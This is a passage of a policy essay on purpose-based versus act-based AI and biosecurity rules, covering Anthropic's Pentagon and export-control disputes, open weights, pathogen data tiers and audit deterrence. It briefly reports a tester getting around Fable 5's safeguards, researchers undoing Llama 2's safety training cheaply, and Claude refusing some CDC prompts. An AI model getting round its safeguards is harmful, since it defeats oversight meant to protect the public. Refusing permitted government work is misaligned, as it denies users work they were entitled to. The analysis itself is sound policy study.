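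Michael also said that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Media reports in the court record linked the questions to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to the use.

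On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act, a law for essential goods, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Hegseth also said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government later conceded that it had no statutory basis for that order.

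### Two laws and two rulings

The formal designation of 3 March relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She called the idea of branding an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government "Orwellian", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict, MeriTalk reported.

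The final rulings differed on whether a supply-chain risk depends on the supplier's purpose.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Key wording | An "adversary" may sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
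| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes, the law is aimed at covert, hostile acts | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

Judge Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also concluded that the government had acted to punish Anthropic for criticising it. Like the court in the whaling case, she compared what the government did with the purpose it declared, and she drew her conclusion largely from its conduct. Hegseth had proposed a law for essential suppliers days before calling the company a threat. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

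The D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 law as an act-based rule, holding that the supply chain risk designation depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. They also found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), they thought the President and the Secretary of War should balance the competing risks.

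Judge Henderson dissented because she thought that "manipulate", in a list with words such as "sabotage", covered only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, agrees with her and warns that the majority's reading could make ordinary licence terms count as a security threat. Under an act-based reading, the government does not have to prove that a supplier is hostile, but an honest supplier cannot use its motives as a defence.

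On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*). Neither court required the Department to keep using Claude. Outlook Business reported that a government lawyer had said the Department would finish phasing it out by 30 September.

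### Who can see a use on a classified network?

Anthropic could not have checked whether the Department respected the two limits, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found were a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not view the Department's prompts, and it could not change a model or shut it down once it was in use. A monitoring tool scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

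The developer can still influence a model through training. Stanciuc reports that the appeals court observed that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Department also worried about future versions. The appeals court accepted that the Department would eventually have to install them, because it could not use AI systems "trapped in amber", and each new version would reflect Anthropic's choices. Judge Lin had been less concerned about this risk, because the Department and its contractors test every version before using it.

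Training a model to refuse works better against a recognisable act than against a purpose. A model can learn to refuse to select human targets. It would have more trouble recognising mass surveillance if each request were only to match two lists of phone numbers, since an analyst tracking one foreign spy might send the same request.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. According to extracts OpenAI published, the Department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a term against "intentionally" using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, which makes that limit depend on purpose. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and involve staff with security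 clearances.

In principle, OpenAI's safeguards give it a better chance than Anthropic had of noticing or blocking a forbidden use. But Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because they do not know how much OpenAI's cleared staff may see or what they may do about it. The Department's own inspectors could audit the use of any supplier's model, much as the Justice Department audited the FBI's searches. But they would be checking whether the use was lawful, and an "all lawful uses" contract sets no further limits for them to check.

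### Eighteen days in June

The government's next dispute with Anthropic concerned models that the company ran on its own service, where it could see much more. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had come out three days earlier. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a provision on military-intelligence end uses and users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter required a licence for access by foreign nationals anywhere, including in the United States, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

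The rule therefore restricted people by nationality, although the stated concern was about purpose. It required a licence for a Canadian nurse in Toronto but not for an American spying for China. Foreigners on Anthropic's staff also needed licences, and Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that they may have included some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that people can register for an account without stating their nationality and can easily disguise their location. An American could also forward a model's answers to a foreigner. By midnight Anthropic had withdrawn both models worldwide.

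Both sides agreed that a tester, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagreed about how dangerous this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the concern about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, because the models could reportedly find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

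Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had turned up only a few minor flaws, which were already known. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce the results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If GPT-5.5 could do the same, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to reduce the danger from this method. But the government may also have worried about what else a more capable model could do once someone got past its safeguards.

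One of the lawyers' two main objections to the order was that using a model may not be an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer, but never gets the weights. The Commerce Department had long treated both remote access to software and chip rental as outside export law, and the Remote Access Security Act, which would change that, was still a bill. Harvard Law Review adds that under export rules, showing compiled software to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

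Foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies, so the government could have argued that access amounts to a slow release of the technology. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build, say, a cyber weapon. That would justify controlling dangerous answers, but a ban on every answer to every foreigner would make sense only if Anthropic's filters did not work.

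The other objection was that the letter was too broad. Such letters usually restrict dealings with particular parties that may be involved in weapons work, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the military-intelligence provision to control every foreign person regardless of country or end use. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

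On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the nationality rule for Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, and a government testing centre had checked its safeguards. Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on future releases. The dispute thus ended with a filter on what the model does for any user, in place of the nationality rule. The Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

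### Review before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for the government to examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Spencer Fane reports that the order directed officials to develop classified tests to decide which models to cover. Coverage would therefore depend on what a model can do, not on what its developer or users want it for.

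OpenAI soon showed what "voluntary" could mean in practice when, on 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. It said it was limiting the release at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework for later releases but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

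The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous release, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to the secrecy and the lack of a legislative basis. Without published criteria, it argues, officials could treat one political party as a trusted partner and exclude the other. In June, days before the letter about Fable 5, Amodei himself called for the government to have the power to block models that present unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism.

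One clear advantage of review before release is that officials can test a model without knowing anything about its future users. A test can show that a model is good at finding software flaws, but not what users will do with the flaws it finds. Reviewers can limit early access to companies that defend critical infrastructure, as they did with Mythos 5, but this controls only who uses the model, and it ends at the wider launch.

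### After someone copies the weights

The June order worked within hours because Anthropic ran Fable 5 on servers it controlled. An order to withdraw Llama would have removed the official download page but left every existing copy in use. A 13-billion-weight model takes about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits on a cheap memory stick.

| How the developer releases the model | What it can see | What it can do about a forbidden use |
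|---|---|---|
| On its own service | Requests, answers and account details | Refuse, suspend the user or withdraw the model |
| On a customer's closed network, as with Claude at the Pentagon | Little or nothing | Rely on the contract and on training, or withhold the next version |
| As downloadable weights | Nothing, unless users publish their work | Sue a user it can identify |

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't enforce a purpose-based rule on people who run their own copies, because it can't see their conversations, accounts or projects. It can't enforce an act-based rule either, because classifiers on its own servers don't check copies running elsewhere, and users can retrain those copies not to refuse. In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200.

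The developer can still limit what the model learns before release. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere filtered dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The model still lacked knowledge of the subject after they trained it on 300 million tokens of related text, but it could use such information if someone included it in the prompt. Filtering was less robust for Evo 2, a DNA model trained without sequences from viruses that infect humans. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training it on sequences from 110 of these viruses. Filtering makes misuse harder for anyone who has the weights, but it also hinders virologists with a good reason to want the missing knowledge.

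The same lack of oversight is why many harmless users want weights. With the weights, a drug company can keep its questions private, and a virologist can keep working on questions that Fable 5 would redirect to a weaker model. But if the model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer cannot take it away from the few people who would misuse it.

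## How can a rule combine purpose and act?

A rule about releasing model weights has to take effect mostly before the release, when there is little evidence of what anyone will use the model for. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring people to explain their purpose only if they perform certain observable acts. They can also accept a declared purpose at the start and check later what people do.

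### Where to ask about purpose

One common combination bans an act but exempts people who can justify their purpose. The rule has to define the act clearly enough for people to know when they need permission, and the authority needs staff who can judge their reasons. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes a graded version for AI tools that predict or design things such as proteins and genomes.

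| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same users, if they have a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
| 4, high | The same users, if they have a specific project that requires it | The same users, if they have a reason to use the tool |

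Purpose therefore matters more as the tool gets more dangerous, and less if the developer keeps control of it. For a full model at level 4, the developer would look at grant documents, check that the institution supports the project and contact a colleague who knows the plans. This evidence is harder to fake than a sentence on a form, though a well-funded front organisation might be able to fake it.

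A regulator can also turn a declared purpose into commitments that an outsider can check. It is much easier to check that six named people are training one model on two named data sets between March and August than to check that they are "working on a vaccine". Chemical weapons inspectors use quantities in a similar way. The regulator needs logs that the user cannot edit, and a quick way to amend the plan, because research rarely goes as expected. If the logs show a seventh person or a third data set, the regulator can act without proving bad intent. However, these checks will not catch someone with bad intent who keeps to the plan.

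Under a lighter arrangement, people can start after a short registration, and officials audit some of them later. This suits activities with many honest users and harms that officials can still stop or repair when they find them.

If the harm is irreversible, an audit may come too late, and a flat ban makes more sense. The ban must cover an act that officials can define and detect, and it should put little burden on harmless users. Carter and Butchello would allow fully open release only at the lowest risk level, because nobody can undo such a release. A legislature can limit a ban to a single step. For example, it might let scientists train a dangerous model for an approved purpose but forbid everyone from publishing the weights.

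### How many audits are enough?

Suppose a company has permission to use restricted data for vaccine research, but could gain an amount g by secretly using the data for something else. The regulator audits a share a of such companies. An audit of a guilty company finds the misuse with probability d, and the company then pays a penalty F. Misuse does not pay if

a × d × F > g.

If the gain is $5 million, the penalty $50 million and the chance of detection 0.5, then

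a > 5 ÷ (0.5 × 50) = 0.2,

so the regulator has to audit more than one case in five. If good logs raise the chance of detection to 0.9, about one case in nine is enough. That is a practical reason to ask for detailed commitments even if the regulator audits only some of the companies. Congress in effect set a at 1 when it required audits of every FBI search about an American.

Penalties can be too small to deter violations. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) note in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats, that California can fine AI developers up to $1 million per violation of its law on frontier models. If the state audited every developer and detected half of all violations, the expected fine would be at most $500,000 per violation. A developer that stood to gain $5 million could then expect to profit unless its conduct counted as ten or more violations.

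A start-up with $2 million in the bank cannot pay $50 million either, so the most it can lose is $2 million unless the regulator requires insurance or a deposit. This may still be enough to deter carelessness, which is usually less profitable than deliberate misuse. If the start-up saves $100,000 by neglecting security, and audits detect this half the time, the regulator has to audit just over one such company in ten to make the neglect unprofitable.

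The formula assumes that the actor wants money and will have to pay any fine. A state weapons programme is not seeking $5 million, and its government can pay a fine or ignore it. A terrorist who expects to die may not care about any penalty. According to a workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, deterrence seems to work weakly for biological weapons, and adversaries' intentions remain poorly understood. Nobody can sensibly estimate g without knowing what an adversary wants.

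The formula also leaves out the harm to everyone else. Some people will still break the rule even if the penalty makes misuse unprofitable on average, which may be tolerable if they steal trade secrets but not if they start a pandemic. To stop actors whom fines do not deter, a rule has to withhold the means in advance or help someone discover the project early.

### Grading data about viruses

Training a biological design model on data about dangerous human viruses is a good test of these combinations because the same data can help develop both vaccines and weapons. In August 2026 the United States had no federal framework for judging the dual-use risks of biological training data, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. They recommend national risk levels, audits and faster access for accredited researchers. Owens's *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports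 that RAND, a research organisation, also included graded access among nine safeguards, despite the risk of slowing science.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. It sorts data into five levels by what an AI model could learn from them.

| Level | Data, in general terms | Condition for access | Examples of safeguards |
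|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, a record of what the user intends |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
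| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the use | Secure research environment, checks on how users type |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses with enhanced traits | Screening in advance | Secure research environment, facial recognition |

In a secure research environment, scientists run their code where the data is stored instead of downloading the data. Staff or software check the results before releasing them, and the environment would not let anyone export the raw weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Some health researchers already work this way with patient records, although not for large AI training runs.

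The scheme would cover only newly created data. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that trying to remove existing data from the internet would probably be futile and could harm public health. Most of the data that future biological models will need do not exist yet, so they could still be controlled.

### Whether leaving data out works

The developers of Evo 2 and of the protein model ESM3 left out data on many viruses, and both models then did worse on tasks involving viruses. The best evidence on how long this protection lasts comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), in which Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on data with and without viral proteins.

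Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had little effect on other proteins. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size. In one test, which correlated the models' predictions of mutation effects with laboratory results, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest model with the full data, but by only 0.071 without the viral data. On other proteins, the two sets of models improved almost equally.

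The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing data. This restored the models' performance on viral proteins for less than $80 of computing, even for the largest model. Larger models cost more to restore, so filtering might protect much larger ones better. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, whose summary, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to publish weights. The experiment weakens that argument where the missing data are public.

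The evidence is more encouraging for controls on the data itself, since nobody can retrain a model on data they cannot get. When Maiwald and colleagues left only some families of viruses out of the training data, the models mostly got worse on those families, and data on other viruses did not make up for the loss. But the team tested only one type of model, trained each version once, and measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

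The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) doubts that anyone can pick out in advance the data whose removal would block dangerous predictions but preserve useful ones. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially important for dangerous capabilities, but they acknowledge that several models predict from genetic sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. Many such sequences are already public, so if future models can learn most of what matters from them, controls on new measurements will achieve little.

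### Three drafts of one rule

A legislator who wanted to regulate this kind of training by purpose could write: "No one may train a biological design model on data about dangerous human viruses except for a peaceful purpose."

A rule about the act alone could say: "No one may train a biological design model on data at level 3 or 4."

A combined rule needs more clauses:

1. Anyone who trains a biological design model on data at level 3 or 4 must do so in an approved secure research environment.
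2. Applicants must name the project, the staff, the data sets, the size of the model and the end date.
3. The authority must decide within 30 days, and applicants can appeal to an independent body.
4. The environment logs every training run, and inspectors audit at least a quarter of the projects each year. Any unapproved departure from the application is a violation, whatever the reason.
5. No one may export the weights of a model trained on level 4 data.

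The levels, secure environments and right of appeal follow Bloomfield and colleagues, who also want a guaranteed timeline. The 30 days are illustrative, and the share of audits is slightly above the example's one in five.

| | Purpose rule | Act rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine laboratory | Can start at once | Cannot do the work | Can start within 30 days, but cannot take a level 4 model home |
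| Careless start-up | Can start at once and store the weights as badly as it likes | Cannot do the work | Has to work where others handle security |
| Concealed weapons programme | Claims to be making vaccines | Breaks the rule in secret, if it can get the data | May get in with a good application, but leaves records and cannot take a level 4 model away |

The combined rule helps most with the start-up. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI may increase the number of "gray zone" actors, such as poorly funded laboratories and newcomers, whose intentions are harmless or unclear but who work at the margins of normal safety procedures. A purpose-based rule does not stop a well-meaning company from leaving its weights on an unprotected server. The combined rule keeps the most dangerous weights off that server, but the company could still take a level 3 model out of the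 environment unless its conditions forbade that.

The vaccine laboratory loses some time and convenience. It has to run its level 4 model inside the environment, and other scientists have to apply for access to repeat the work. The loss would be much greater under the act rule, which would stop the project.

A weapons programme hidden inside a real research institute could probably write a convincing application. It would then have to make its work look like vaccine research while its staff and training runs were logged. It might still learn something useful from results that passed the checks. More likely, it would avoid the environment and train on public data, or produce new data in its own laboratory. A government willing to break the weapons treaty would be unlikely to obey a ban on training. The rule could deny such a programme other people's data and might give investigators a lead,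 but it could not by itself stop a capable state.

### Paperwork, secrecy and suspicion

If 500 laboratories each spent 40 hours on an application, the total would be 20,000 hours, or about 11 researchers working full time for a year. Waiting for a decision could be a greater burden. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, and scientists have complained of arbitrary or obscure decisions. Secure environments with enough computing power are also expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for building them and users to contribute to the running costs.

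Restricted access also makes it harder for outsiders to find out what a model can do. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) raises this problem in discussing companies that keep their biological tools private. *The time window before biological AI spreads* makes a similar point about closed data sets, which can leave outsiders uncertain about a model's capabilities. Admitting independent testers to a secure environment could reduce the problem, but more people would then have access.

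Anyone who judges purposes can favour some applicants over others, and the bias towards rich institutions in AI companies' vetting could easily recur here. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted a person, rather than automated checks, to assess applications. That would help a good laboratory whose paperwork is unusual, but it would also let an official favour a well-connected one. Bloomfield and colleagues would have an independent Pathogen Data Board write the rules, partly because the NIH has often overseen the same scientists it funds.

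The heaviest monitoring would fall on scientists who have already passed the strictest checks. Recognising users by how they type takes months of tracking, and decoy records have to be convincing enough to fool a thief without misleading an honest researcher. Suppose 2,000 people use the environments and software wrongly flags 1 per cent of them each week. That makes

2,000 × 0.01 × 52 = 1,040

false alarms a year, possibly without a single spy among the users. A laboratory might reasonably decide to study something else.

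### Bright lines or judgment

A simple line makes lying about purpose useless. If nobody may export weights trained on level 4 data, a weapons programme gains nothing by calling itself a vaccine project, and a company gains little by lobbying the official who handles its case. Scientists can also learn what the rule requires before they plan an experiment. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older US policies for requiring researchers to say whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Their own draft levels use the same phrase about what data might teach a model, so they want the Board to replace it with specific virus families, data types and quantities.

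GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, which makes their results hard to compare. NTI adds that evaluations cannot guide policy until someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. Without such a limit, a regulator who receives a test score still has to decide what to do, probably under pressure from the developer.

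However, a fixed line can miss new dangers. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want safeguards to identify dangerous functions instead of relying on static lists. According to NTI, critics of the Senate bill on DNA screening warn that comparing orders with known sequences may miss AI-designed sequences that work the same way but look different. Someone with expertise and discretion could investigate an order that matched nothing on the list.

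Discretion also helps when a line blocks urgent work. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, suggests that the proposed levels might have restricted early studies of how the virus enters cells and escapes antibodies. Vaccine developers used such data before the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic in March 2020. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related article by Bloomfield and others, would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020 a panel might not have met yet, and if it had, it would have had to decide before anyone knew how far the virus would spread.

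An automatic exception would avoid the meeting, but someone would have to choose the trigger. If the trigger had been the WHO's declaration of an international emergency, the data would have become open on 30 January, 20 days after scientists shared the first genome. A government could leave data on every newly discovered human virus open for the first few months and restrict it later, but by then other people would have copies.
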